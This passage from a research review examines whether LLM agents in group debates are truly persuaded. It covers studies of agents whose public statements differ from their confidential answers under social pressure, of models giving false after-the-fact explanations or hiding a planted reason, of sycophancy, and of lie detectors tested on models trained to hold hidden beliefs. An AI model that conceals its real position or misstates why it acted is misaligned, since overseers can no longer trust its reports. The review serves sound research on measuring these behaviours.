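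| Change to the label | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own response instead of a peer's | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| A professor instead of an ordinary person | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| A strong track record instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. The preference for text labelled as the agent's own is unrelated to the merit of the argument, and since all the agents were copies of one model, that text was no more likely to be right. Giving more weight to a track record than to a title is more sensible, because a record is direct evidence of reliability. All three models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with no description. Role descriptions in a simulation can act as labels of this kind. The electrician agent might cite blank ballots as its reason for changing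 its stance when it changed partly because its prompt had called the other speaker a civics teacher.

Batra and colleagues also blocked attention to the peers' messages from all later text. Attention is the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. The block removed the whole effect in Llama and Gemma and 80 percent of it in Qwen, which also carries earlier text forward in another way.

### Whether an early decision can still rest on the argument

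A model processes a peer's message before it writes anything, and it may weigh the argument then. A person who is persuaded by an argument immediately and explains it a moment later is still giving the true reason. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning can be faithful even if the model produced it after reaching its conclusion. The large effect of the peers' reasoning is consistent with this, because an agent that only deferred to its peers should have moved about as far when it saw only their answer. The truncation test is therefore much stronger evidence about when an agent changed its answer than about why.

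An explanation written after a decision can be false. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of reasoning models to change their choices about whether to use a tool. The models often rationalized the new choice in their written reasoning, although the intervention had caused it.

Researchers could help separate the two possibilities by making the agent answer right after it reads either a valid proof or a flawed version of it, before it writes any explanation. If only the valid proof changed the agent's answer, the agent would have responded to the argument's merit while reading. Its later explanation could then be accurate even though writing it had no effect on the answer.

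Batra and colleagues tested only open models with about 8 to 10 billion parameters, so their percentages may not carry over to much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues made two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, answer before they had finished reasoning. Each model worked alone. The early answers often matched the final ones from the beginning on questions that mostly required recall, but on graduate-level science questions they started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Large models can therefore also settle on an answer before they reason, but they seem to need the reasoning when a question takes several steps to work out. Most opinion questions don't, so I expect early decisions to be common on them even in large models.

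### What agreement is worth after a debate

If three agents in a transcript end up giving the same answer for the same reason, a reader may take this as three separate judgments. Batra and colleagues estimated how many independent voters such a group is worth. Suppose each agent's correctness varies from question to question with variance v, and any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The average of three agents then has variance v(1 + 2ρ)/3, while the average of n independent agents has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

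n = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

Three agents count as three independent voters if there is no correlation between them, and as 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5. On questions that had initially divided the agents, the three counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, which implies a correlation above 0.9. Agents that worked alone for the same number of rounds still counted as 1.70 to 2.10 voters.

A low number doesn't prove conformity, because the agents' correctness would also become perfectly correlated if one agent found the right answer and convinced the others with a proof. But then accuracy should rise substantially, and after three rounds it was only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points higher than in a majority vote before the debate. Unanimous wrong answers became more common than among agents working alone, rising from 6.6 to 9.8 percent of questions for Qwen, from 11.8 to 19.2 percent for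 Llama, and by 3.6 percentage points for Gemma. When most of the agents started out wrong, debate ended with all three on that wrong answer 76 percent of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54 percent for Qwen and 43 percent for Llama without communication.

The agents also kept arguing after their positions had settled. In the twelve-round debates, no answers changed after the first round in 90 percent of the Qwen groups and 70 percent of the Llama groups. Yet between the first and eleventh rounds, the average message grew by 224 characters for Qwen and 573 for Llama. Much of the reasoning in a long transcript may therefore come after the positions have stopped changing.

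### Asking the agent afterwards

A researcher could also interview the agent after the discussion. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using answers whose cause they knew because they had planted it. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a reason to leave out an obvious choice into the model's reasoning. The obvious choice appeared in more than 99 percent of lists without the insertion, but in only 7 to 44 percent with it, so written reasoning can affect an answer.

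The researchers then asked why the item was missing. When the planted reason was respectable, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, Qwen3-235B acknowledged it 70.9 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35.3 percent and Qwen3-8B 14.2 percent. When the reason was hatred of humans, the rates were 17.9, 5.1 and 1.0 percent. In the remaining cases, the models usually offered unrelated explanations. Since Qwen3-235B acknowledged the respectable reason so much more often, an inability to identify the cause probably doesn't fully explain why it left out the hateful one. Training may have made it unlikely to repeat hateful statements. An agent that changed its stance because of social pressure might likewise give a more presentable reason.

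Whether a model can report on its own processing at all is a separate question. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped cause the report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a stricter definition that also requires privileged access, meaning that the model can learn something about itself more easily than an outside observer could.

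The best evidence for introspection comes from experiments in which researchers insert into a model a pattern of activity that represents a concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers tell the model that half of the trials contain an injected "thought" and ask whether it detects one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes detect the injection and name the concept. But when Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified "all caps", it also called the thought "overly intense", which may have been an embellishment. Even a correct report could include invented details. Noticing a single concept is also much simpler than explaining why one's view on compulsory voting changed.

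Other results are closer to the explanation a researcher wants. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) argues that models can describe complex processes behind their decisions, and *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuned models reported how much weight they gave different attributes when choosing. But *Don't Ask* also cites evidence that models' descriptions of their own personalities are stable and human-like yet don't match their behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports a negative result for judgments about language.

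Interviewing a simulated agent may also fail to explain its change, because the agent can simply repeat its earlier public explanation, which is usually in the prompt. If the program passes on the complete earlier text unchanged, including any private reasoning, the model recomputes the same internal states over that text and could in principle draw on them instead. If the program summarizes the conversation or drops the reasoning, the agent has no more information about its change than any other reader of that text.

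A researcher can check whether the interview adds anything by giving the same transcript to a different model and asking why the electrician agent moved. Each explanation implies a prediction, for instance that the agent would have stayed at "oppose" if the teacher had never mentioned blank ballots, which the researcher can test by rerunning the simulation without that remark. If the agent's explanations predict the results of these reruns no better than the other model's, the agent has shown no special knowledge of why it changed.

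## Does the agent answer differently in private?

A researcher can check whether an agent keeps its new stance when no other agent can read the answer, instead of asking it why it changed. If an agent playing an electrician tells another agent "I mostly agree with you now" but picks "oppose" when asked privately, the discussion has changed only its public statement. A social psychologist would call this compliance without acceptance.

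Researchers compare each of the agent's public statements with an answer it gives in private, ideally at the same point in the discussion and with the same role and transcript. Two calls to the model can produce different answers by chance, so researchers also need to know how often the answers differ when the agent has no reason to hide anything.

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, compared agents' public and confidential decisions. Two agents running on the same model discussed a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a manuscript, with roles that favoured opposite decisions. In some versions, the prompt added that one agent stood to gain from agreeing with the other, or to lose from disagreeing. Averaged over ten models, that agent's public and confidential decisions differed in 2.8 percent of turns without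 this addition and 39.9 percent with it. When the extra background supported the agent's own position instead, they differed in 0.5 percent, so the longer prompt alone doesn't explain the increase. Under pressure to agree, the two decisions differed in 9.3 percent of turns for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than 90 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The prompt never told the agents to agree, yet one wrote in a confidential answer that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum" although the evidence for the promotion was insufficient. But the prompt did tell the agents which answers were confidential, and a model may have learned from fiction and office memoirs that people speak differently off the record. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential answer as a second output to compare with the public one, without assuming that it reveals a belief.

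### Agents that object only in private

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) simulated groups in which most members privately object to a policy. Each of the 100 scenarios has 20 agents, 16 with an assigned objection and 4 who support the policy. In one scenario, a homeowners' association wants to phase out gas-powered leaf blowers. In the prompt, YS gave the objectors the view that the timetable is too fast and the cost too high, told them that everyone who speaks at meetings sounds enthusiastic, and instructed them to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

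The program first asked each agent privately for its true opinion, then ran two rounds of discussion with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. Between 64 percent (GPT-4o mini) and 94 percent (Kimi-K2.7) of the objectors conformed in public. YS then removed both the description of apparent support and the instruction to fit in from the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 92 percent to 52, the lowest of any model. Kimi's rate hardly changed and was still the highest, at 92 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 79 percent to 89.

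YS concludes that the conformity comes from the interaction, not the instructions. The second experiment only partly supports this, because YS describes removing just those two parts of the prompt. The prompt presumably still explained who had endorsed the policy, and YS had asked for scenarios in which that endorsement made dissent risky. The leaf-blower scenario includes a warning that opponents could look "anti-environment".

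A program scored the statements by counting supportive and opposing keywords, and it treated a statement with neither as conforming. It would therefore score an objector that only asked how the phase-out would work as hiding its view. This method doesn't necessarily inflate the conformity rate. When people judged 100 of GPT-4o mini's scenarios, they found conformity in 70.1 percent of cases, compared with 57.8 percent for the program.

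A more serious problem is that the private question came before the discussion. If another agent's argument persuaded an objector that the leaf-blower rule was sensible, the objector's later statement of support would still count as public conformity despite a private objection. Without a second private answer after the discussion, we can't tell how often this happened.

YS's explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group wrongly thinks that few others share its doubts. If that were the whole explanation, objectors should speak up once they learn that others agree with them. YS tested this by having one agent announce that an anonymous poll had found 80 percent of the group privately opposed. Opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 36 percent of Llama's scenarios, compared with 9 percent when the agent only voiced its own concerns. But for GPT-4o the poll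 produced such a rise less often than the voiced concerns did (25 against 48 percent), and for Kimi neither ever did. Perhaps the agents doubted the poll, but Kimi's silence, at least, needs another explanation.

### Agents that change without saying so

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and in some runs up to three of them were told to maintain a particular false answer. After every round, the researchers used a separate call to ask each agent without such instructions the same question. Another model then classified these private answers and the agents' public messages.

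When three agents were instructed to maintain the false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6 percent of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. When no agent had this instruction, 0.6 percent of agents ended up with the false answer, so the models would rarely have reached it on their own. The table shows how often an agent's public message matched its private answer.

| Public message | Private answer false (% of turns) | Private answer true (% of turns) |
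|---|---|---|
| Endorses the false claim | 34.3 | 2.3 |
| Rejects it | 7.4 | 61.9 |
| Hedges, ignores it or is unrelated | 58.3 | 35.8 |

In one discussion about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, an agent called Grace privately gave the false answer, Orchies, before and after a round. In its public message that round, Grace said that many participants had come across Amsterdam, the correct answer, and asked what might explain the discrepancy. A reader of the transcript would probably think Grace was undecided.

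Because the private question came after the round, some agents might have changed their answer after speaking. Huang and colleagues found that in 87.7 percent of the turns with a false private answer, the agent had already given that answer before the round. They also found that when no other message came between an agent's statement and its private answer, agents with a false private answer hedged or ignored the claim 54 to 56 percent of the time, almost as often as in the full data.

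The gap shows that the transcript misses most of the change, but not that the agents were concealing anything. The agents were prompted to chat naturally and ask questions, and they didn't have to state an answer. Huang and colleagues point out that agents with the true answer rejected the false claim far more often than agents with the false answer endorsed it. We might expect the same in an ordinary conversation, where someone who disagrees has more reason to speak than someone who would only repeat what others have said.

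### Why the two results differ

YS's agents kept their private view partly because the program kept putting the objection in their prompt. It also asked the private question before anyone could argue against the objection. Huang and colleagues' agents had no assigned answer. Each private answer drew on the model's existing knowledge and the last five rounds of conversation, so the discussion could change it.

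Whether an agent answers differently in private also depends on the subject. A neighbour's enthusiasm for electric leaf blowers doesn't lower their price, so an agent that objects to the cost has little reason to change its mind in private, though it may have a reason to keep quiet. When the question is where a painter was born, other people's answers are evidence, and disagreeing carries little social risk. This contrast fits Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between normative influence, in the first case, and informational influence, in the second.

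*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested the two influences on the same question. Each model voted on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, after reading that it preferred one and its peers preferred the other. Four of six models followed their peers more often when the ballot carried the voter's name than when it was anonymous. A fifth, GPT-5.1, hardly responded to the name but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect its evaluation. The same five models conformed more when the prompt said that the peers had seen the room's walls and lighting. Llama 3.1 8B responded to neither influence. So one model can respond to both, and the setting may determine which one a study detects. In the study by Shapira and colleagues described earlier, whether the user could see the answer made little difference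 on factual questions.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues asked for both answers during the discussion and also found agents conforming mainly in public, so the timing of YS's private question can't fully explain the contrast. Their agents, like YS's, had assigned roles and faced decisions with social consequences. The public and confidential decisions rarely differed until the prompt gave an agent a reason to agree, so the roles alone produced little gap on average. Neither study tested social pressure on agents without assigned roles or views. A researcher could test this by letting agents form their own view of a policy, putting them under the same pressure, and asking them privately for their view before and after the discussion.

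Huang and colleagues relate their result to research on people, in which minorities tend to change others' private judgments more than their public behaviour. In their own data, private change doesn't seem to require a group. When one agent maintained the false answer to a single partner, the partner privately held that answer at the end in 45.6 percent of cases, compared with 39.3 percent of the other agents in a group of ten.

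### How much withheld dissent a group can tolerate

An agent that still disagrees in private may speak up later, but one that has accepted the majority's answer won't. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, use this difference to predict when a group can recover from a mistake. In their model, each agent has a private answer and a public answer, each either right or wrong.

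- With probability c, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalization rate.
- Otherwise it states its own answer and may reconsider. The chance that it reconsiders is proportional to the share of visible statements that disagree with it, and reaches ρ when all of them do. Reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability r.

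The net correction rate, γ = ρ(2r − 1), is the rate at which reconsidering moves agents to the right answer minus the rate at which it moves them away from it. If agents facing unanimous disagreement reconsider half the time (ρ = 0.5) and then reach the right answer 80 percent of the time (r = 0.8), then γ = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Now suppose that almost everyone in a large group is wrong and only a few agents are privately right. Those few always face a wrong majority. A share c of them withhold their answer, and a share a of those adopt the wrong one, so the minority loses ca of its members. The other 1 − c speak up. On average, each of them brings ρr agents over to the right answer and has a chance ρ(1 − r) of being talked out of it, for a net gain of γ. The minority therefore grows if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, which means that c must be below

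c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.3 and a = 0.6, the threshold is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. With a = 0.1, it rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Suppose 100 agents in a much larger group have the right answer but withhold it half the time. If a = 0.6, they lose 30 members and gain 15, and the right answer starts to die out. If a = 0.1, they lose 5 and gain 15, and it spreads. (This ignores the one-round delay before others read a statement, which doesn't affect the threshold.) Without any internalization, the threshold is 1, so the group can recover as long as some agents speak up some of the time.

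The assumption that agents come to adopt what they say needs separate evidence. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that gave the true answer privately and then spoke first in the next round. After that round, 27.8 percent of those that had publicly endorsed the false claim held it privately, compared with 1.8 percent of those that had publicly rejected it. But an agent that endorsed the claim may have been wavering before it spoke. To find out whether the statement itself has an effect, a researcher would have to randomly assign what the agent says.

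Mansuri and colleagues tested their model on a simulated hiring panel of five agents and two candidates. Every finding about a candidate is positive and counts equally. The shared briefing has three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger, but the stronger candidate has more in total once the agents pool their private notes. In each of three rounds, an agent publicly recommends a candidate and may disclose one note, and the researchers ask for its private choice in a separate call.

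As predicted, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate exceeded their own threshold. The same was true on two of three other sets of tasks. When the researchers replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, the gain nearly disappeared. Replacing every public answer with the agent's private one increased the gain only for GPT-4o mini, the one model of the four whose public and private answers had differed.

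### What switching reasoning off did

Mansuri and colleagues also ran six models on the hiring task with reasoning off, or at its lowest setting for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it can't be turned off. This had no consistent effect on how often agents withheld dissent. Internalization fell or stayed the same, while net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six models. In the formula, a smaller a and a larger γ both raise the threshold, so the group can tolerate more withholding.

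The measurement counts a round as internalization whenever an agent that privately disagreed with the majority now gives the majority's answer both publicly and privately. This includes agents that changed their minds because of good evidence, so the measurement alone can't show that reasoning makes agents more conformist. The hiring task makes such evidence-based changes likely. A well-informed panelist starts with five findings for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker. If two colleagues each disclose a new finding for the weaker candidate, that candidate leads six to five. A panelist that counts correctly should now switch to the wrong candidate, and the method would record this as withheld dissent followed by internalization.

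Something like this probably happened often. For the models that reason by default, the disclosed evidence favoured the majority in most of the rounds counted as withholding. These models also tended to disclose the notes that supported their own choice, so their colleagues saw a one-sided sample. Reasoning may have made the agents better at weighing the evidence they saw but also made that evidence less representative.

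The net correction rate has a similar problem. The formula assumes that disagreement prompts agents to reconsider, but GPT-4o mini's private answers changed whether or not any disagreement was visible. It also has no term for the content of an argument, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. According to Mansuri and colleagues, these recoveries happened when a private note reached the rest of the group.

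### What a private question measures

An assigned view may only be part of a role. YS's prompt gives the objection under the heading "YOUR PRIVATE BELIEF", so an agent that objects in private may only be repeating its instructions. The heading also suggests a character who keeps the view quiet. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws on the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between acting out a role and realizing it. A model would give the assigned view in either case, so its private answer can't show which it is doing. This may not matter to a researcher who wants to know how a character would behave, but it is a reason to be wary of concluding that the model itself dissents.

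The hidden call also usually contains the transcript, so the peers can still influence the answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in stated belief as the difference between a model's answers with and without the accumulated text. Asking an agent privately during a discussion yields only the answer with that text. Huang and colleagues' agents almost never gave the false answer before the discussion, and would presumably stop giving it if the program deleted the conversation.

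Huang and colleagues originally told agents to answer from their knowledge "and what was discussed", so a false answer might have been a summary of the conversation. An agent that had conceded in public might also have been staying consistent with its own messages. Because private answers never enter the discussion, the researchers could rebuild the prompts from saved logs and ask new questions at the same points. In the first, they asked for the answer the agent itself believed and added that it could disagree with the discussion. In the second, they asked the same thing but removed the labels that showed which messages were the agent's own. In the third, they asked what the group had concluded.

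| Question | Agents giving the false answer (%) | Originally false answers that stayed false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 58.8 | |
| The agent's own answer | 53.1 | 86.4 |
| The same, with its own messages unlabelled | 53.9 | 86.4 |
| The group's conclusion | 61.5 | 89.6 |

Most of the false answers remained, so neither summarizing nor consistency explains them. The agents could also tell the questions apart, since in 13.7 percent of cases where an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer, it gave the true one as its own. Huang and colleagues conclude that the false answers reflect conformity to the consensus an agent perceives, because 92.4 percent of the agents that gave the false answer as their own also attributed it to the group. But an agent that had treated the other agents' statements as evidence would do the same, so this overlap doesn't distinguish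 conformity from ordinary updating.

The wording mattered much more for some models than others. Asking for the agent's own view lowered the share of false answers from 69.8 to 54.8 percent for Gemma 4 but left Mistral Small 3.2's almost unchanged. The available options can matter too. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed with the choices they made. The two matched much better when a model could be neutral or abstain while stating its values. When it could also abstain from the choices, the correlation fell to around zero or below. A private question that forces a choice may therefore produce a stance where the model has no stable preference. Ni and Zou instead look for an agent's private side in the model's internal activity.

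Some private answers may reflect neither the agent's role nor the discussion. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024) found that some agents, when reflecting after a discussion, gave opinions they hadn't held beforehand and that nobody had expressed in the chat.

Finally, it matters whether the agent gives its public and private answers in one reply or two. Qian's prompt required the option to be consistent with the public reply, which makes the two more likely to match. Mansuri and colleagues used separate calls because they expected a model that had just committed to a public answer to keep its private one consistent with it. But when they compared the methods, the private answer was more likely to stay opposed to the majority in a joint reply, so the same round counted as withholding without internalization. This may be because the joint prompt in the hiring task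 asked for the private answer first, when there was no public answer to match, and reminded the agent of its previous recommendation, which the separate private call did not. The withholding rate was fairly stable across the two methods, but the internalization rate, and therefore the threshold c*, depended on which one the researchers used.

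## Can the model's internal states show whether it was persuaded?

An agent's public statements and private answers are both text. If a model's weights are available, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes before it writes anything.

### How a lens turns a layer into words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a fixed series of steps called layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. The list after each layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next token.

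The simplest way to read an earlier layer is the logit lens, which applies the final conversion early, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The result is a ranked list of words. This works poorly in early layers, where the model may store information in a different format. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ would change the final hidden states, at that point in the text and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix J<sub>ℓ</sub> per layer, and the lens computes

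softmax(W norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub>))

where h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the hidden state, norm rescales it, W is the model's own conversion into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without J<sub>ℓ</sub>, the formula is the logit lens. The top-ranked words are the ones that the hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers using the lens. When they replaced the "spider" component of the hidden states with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacements like this produced the predicted answer in 70 percent of trials on 50 similar prompts.

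### A fact that nobody states

Ni and Zou used this lens on agents that had given in to a majority. They first looked for the agent's original answer, a multiple-choice letter, which ranked first for only about 6 percent of these agents. This doesn't show that the rest had been persuaded, because the method also missed disagreement that the researchers knew was there. In a control, a coordinator told agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer, and the agent's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases.

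They therefore looked for a step on the way to the answer.

1. An agent completes a statement alone, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". To answer "Madrid", the model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody writes down. Ni and Zou call this unstated step the bridge, and they use only facts that the model knows.
2. Three scripted peers all complete the statement with "Rome", the answer to a different question whose bridge is Italy.
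3. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again.
4. At the point where the second answer begins, the researchers check whether "Spain" is among the lens's top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They do this in a set of layers chosen in advance, and subtract the rate for an unrelated control bridge.

A reading of 0.85 therefore means that the original bridge's rate of appearing in the top 100 was 85 percentage points higher than the control's. The table shows the readings for agents that adopted the peers' answer, first with their own earlier answer in the prompt and then with that answer replaced by "(answer submitted)".

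| Model | Gave in, own answer visible (%) | Reading | Gave in, own answer hidden (%) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25 | 0.24 | 36 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 73 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.25 |

When the earlier answer was visible, three of the four models still clearly represented the original bridge while stating the peers' answer. Ni and Zou call such agents silent dissenters. Logit lens readings in the same layers were low, at most 0.06.

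The size of the effect depends on the cutoff. If only the top 10 words count, the reading falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. But when Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cutoff, the original bridge ranked above the control in all four models, including Llama. The Spanish example is easy to explain but not typical. In three of the models, no agent gave in on a question about a capital city, so the results come mainly from questions about birthplaces and universities.

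The Llama agents' reading was close to zero, but this doesn't show that most of them had been persuaded. In another control, a coordinator required agents to state a wrong answer whatever they believed. Nearly all complied, and the reading for the original bridge was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.00 and 0.04 for the other models. An agent that has been told what to say may never work out its own answer, so a high reading is more informative than a low one.

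### Hiding the agent's earlier answer

The bridge, "Spain", remained readable in all four models when the agent's earlier answer, "Madrid", was hidden, so the agent could not have recovered it from that answer. It was also readable when the agent had never answered before. The model must therefore be able to work out the bridge from the question alone.

This makes "dissent" too strong a word. The agent may not have held on to any earlier view, since any fresh copy of the model would compute the same bridge on reading the question. The readable bridge could be a habit, like that of a person who accepts that Pluto is no longer a planet but still thinks of it when asked to list the planets.

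Hiding an agent's first answer also changed how often it gave in. The rate rose from 8 to 89 percent for Qwen3.5-4B and fell from 90 to 71 percent for Llama. This may matter more than the lens readings to anyone running a simulation, because some designs, such as Jang and colleagues' basic version, leave the first answer out of the agent's prompt. A reader of the transcript could then mistake the effect of that omission for the effect of the discussion.

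The jump for Qwen3.5-4B may come from copying text rather than from conformity. The peers repeat one sentence word for word, and the agent has to complete the same sentence. A language model may copy the ending it has just seen three times, unless the context also contains its own, different ending.

### Putting the bridge back

Ni and Zou tested whether agents that had given in could still use the original bridge by adding its lens direction to the agents' hidden states. The original answer then became the most likely next word in 41 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 percent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 percent when they added an unrelated bridge's direction. The figure was at most 4 percent in Gemma and zero in Llama. Adding the original answer's own direction worked in every model, so the failures in Gemma and Llama weren't due to a faulty technique, though they may still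 reflect where and how the researchers intervened.

These results are exploratory, and Ni and Zou picked the most effective signal strength afterwards. The results show that strengthening the signal for "Spain" can bring back "Madrid" in the Qwen models. The signal was evidently too weak to do this at its natural strength, and it remains unclear whether it influenced the answer at all.

The internal readings didn't make groups more accurate either. In free debates among three copies of a model, Ni and Zou counted the candidate answer that the lens ranked highest as each agent's vote. In the first round after the initial answers, these votes were right 69 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 81 percent for the stated answers. The stated answers were at least as accurate in every model.

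### What happens inside a model that yields

Other studies have looked for the layer at which pressure changes the answer, and their results for Llama 3.1 8B are roughly consistent. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to the answer letters after a user had endorsed a wrong option. The model's preferences with and without the user's opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the wrong answer suggested by a physician overtook the correct one at layer 17.

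Wang and colleagues report that the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer when the user had given an opinion. There would then have been little to override, which fits poorly with their title. But Ni and Zou's failed control suggests that checking answer letters can fail to reveal a view the model isn't about to state.

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama arguments from three other models that unanimously supported a wrong answer. Llama switched to that answer on 75.8 percent of the questions it had answered correctly and confidently alone. They then used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. Copying the layer 12 state from a run without peers left the answer wrong, because later layers still took in the peers' messages. Copying the state at layer 18 or later restored about 97 percent of the lost probability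 of the correct answer. The peers' influence therefore entered at around layers 14 to 18. It came through attention, which agrees with Batra and colleagues' blocking test. Wang and colleagues also patched Llama, but at its last layer, where the answer is nearly finished, so their successful patch is weaker evidence of how the answer arose.

Finding the layer doesn't show whether the model was persuaded, because a model that followed a valid proof would also have to take in the peers' messages and change its answer at some layer. In both patching experiments the pressure always favoured a wrong answer, so we can't compare the result with what happens when a good argument corrects a model.

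Kumarappan and Mujoo varied the arguments and found that their content mattered mainly in one of two message formats. When the peers' messages appeared in the user's turn, deliberately weak, almost nonsensical arguments lowered the rate at which the model gave in from 75.8 to 30.3 percent. When the same messages appeared as the model's own earlier turns, the rate fell only from 97.8 to 93.0 percent. Adding a single peer that argued for the correct answer made the model give in much less often, but a bare statement of that answer had 80 to 90 percent of the same effect.

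They also compared these models with base models, which have had no training on human feedback. The base models gave in at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons, so a habit of pleasing people, learned from their ratings, can't be the main cause here.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the strongest claim that models detect a user's error even when they agree with it. In twelve open models, many of the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that distinguished true from false statements also distinguished true from false opinions stated by users. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69 to 70 percent.

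This is good evidence that the heads help the model resist a user who is wrong, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Pandey identified the signal by averaging over prompts, and Gemma normally resisted the user in most of them. The average could come largely from those cases, so it doesn't establish that the signal was present whenever the model gave in.

### Readable, used and believed

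A model can also represent something without using it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" was equally readable with the lens whatever the task was. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal states, Claude named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote in Spanish despite the replacement.

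Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap for judgments of correctness. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when solving the problem. The researchers could read Llama's verdict from its hidden states, but altering that signal barely changed its decision. In Gemma, altering the signal did change the decision. When the researchers altered an answer, the model's stated verdict could also change afterwards to match it.

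Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the truth, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in deciding what to output. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence matters in practice. For example, one earlier method's accuracy at identifying true statements fell from more than 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once the statements included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

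Ni and Zou's bridge meets these requirements only in part. There is some evidence that the Qwen models use it. But the lens detects the word "Spain", which doesn't show that the model takes "the Sagrada Familia is in Spain" to be true. Agents that gave in also represented the peers' bridge, with readings of 0.40 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 for Gemma and 0.16 for Qwen3.6-27B. If a readable word were enough for belief, some of these agents might believe both. Ni and Zou write that their reading doesn't show that the agent believes the bridge.

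Methods designed to detect insincerity also have trouble. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. Every detector that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

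### From facts to opinions

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, but Pandey found direct evidence that opinions work differently. When models agreed with users on contested questions, they used many of the same attention heads, but the signal pointed in an almost unrelated direction, and silencing the heads had only small and inconsistent effects. Herrmann and Levinstein also point out that researchers can't use contested questions to check a belief detector's accuracy, because the correct answers aren't known.

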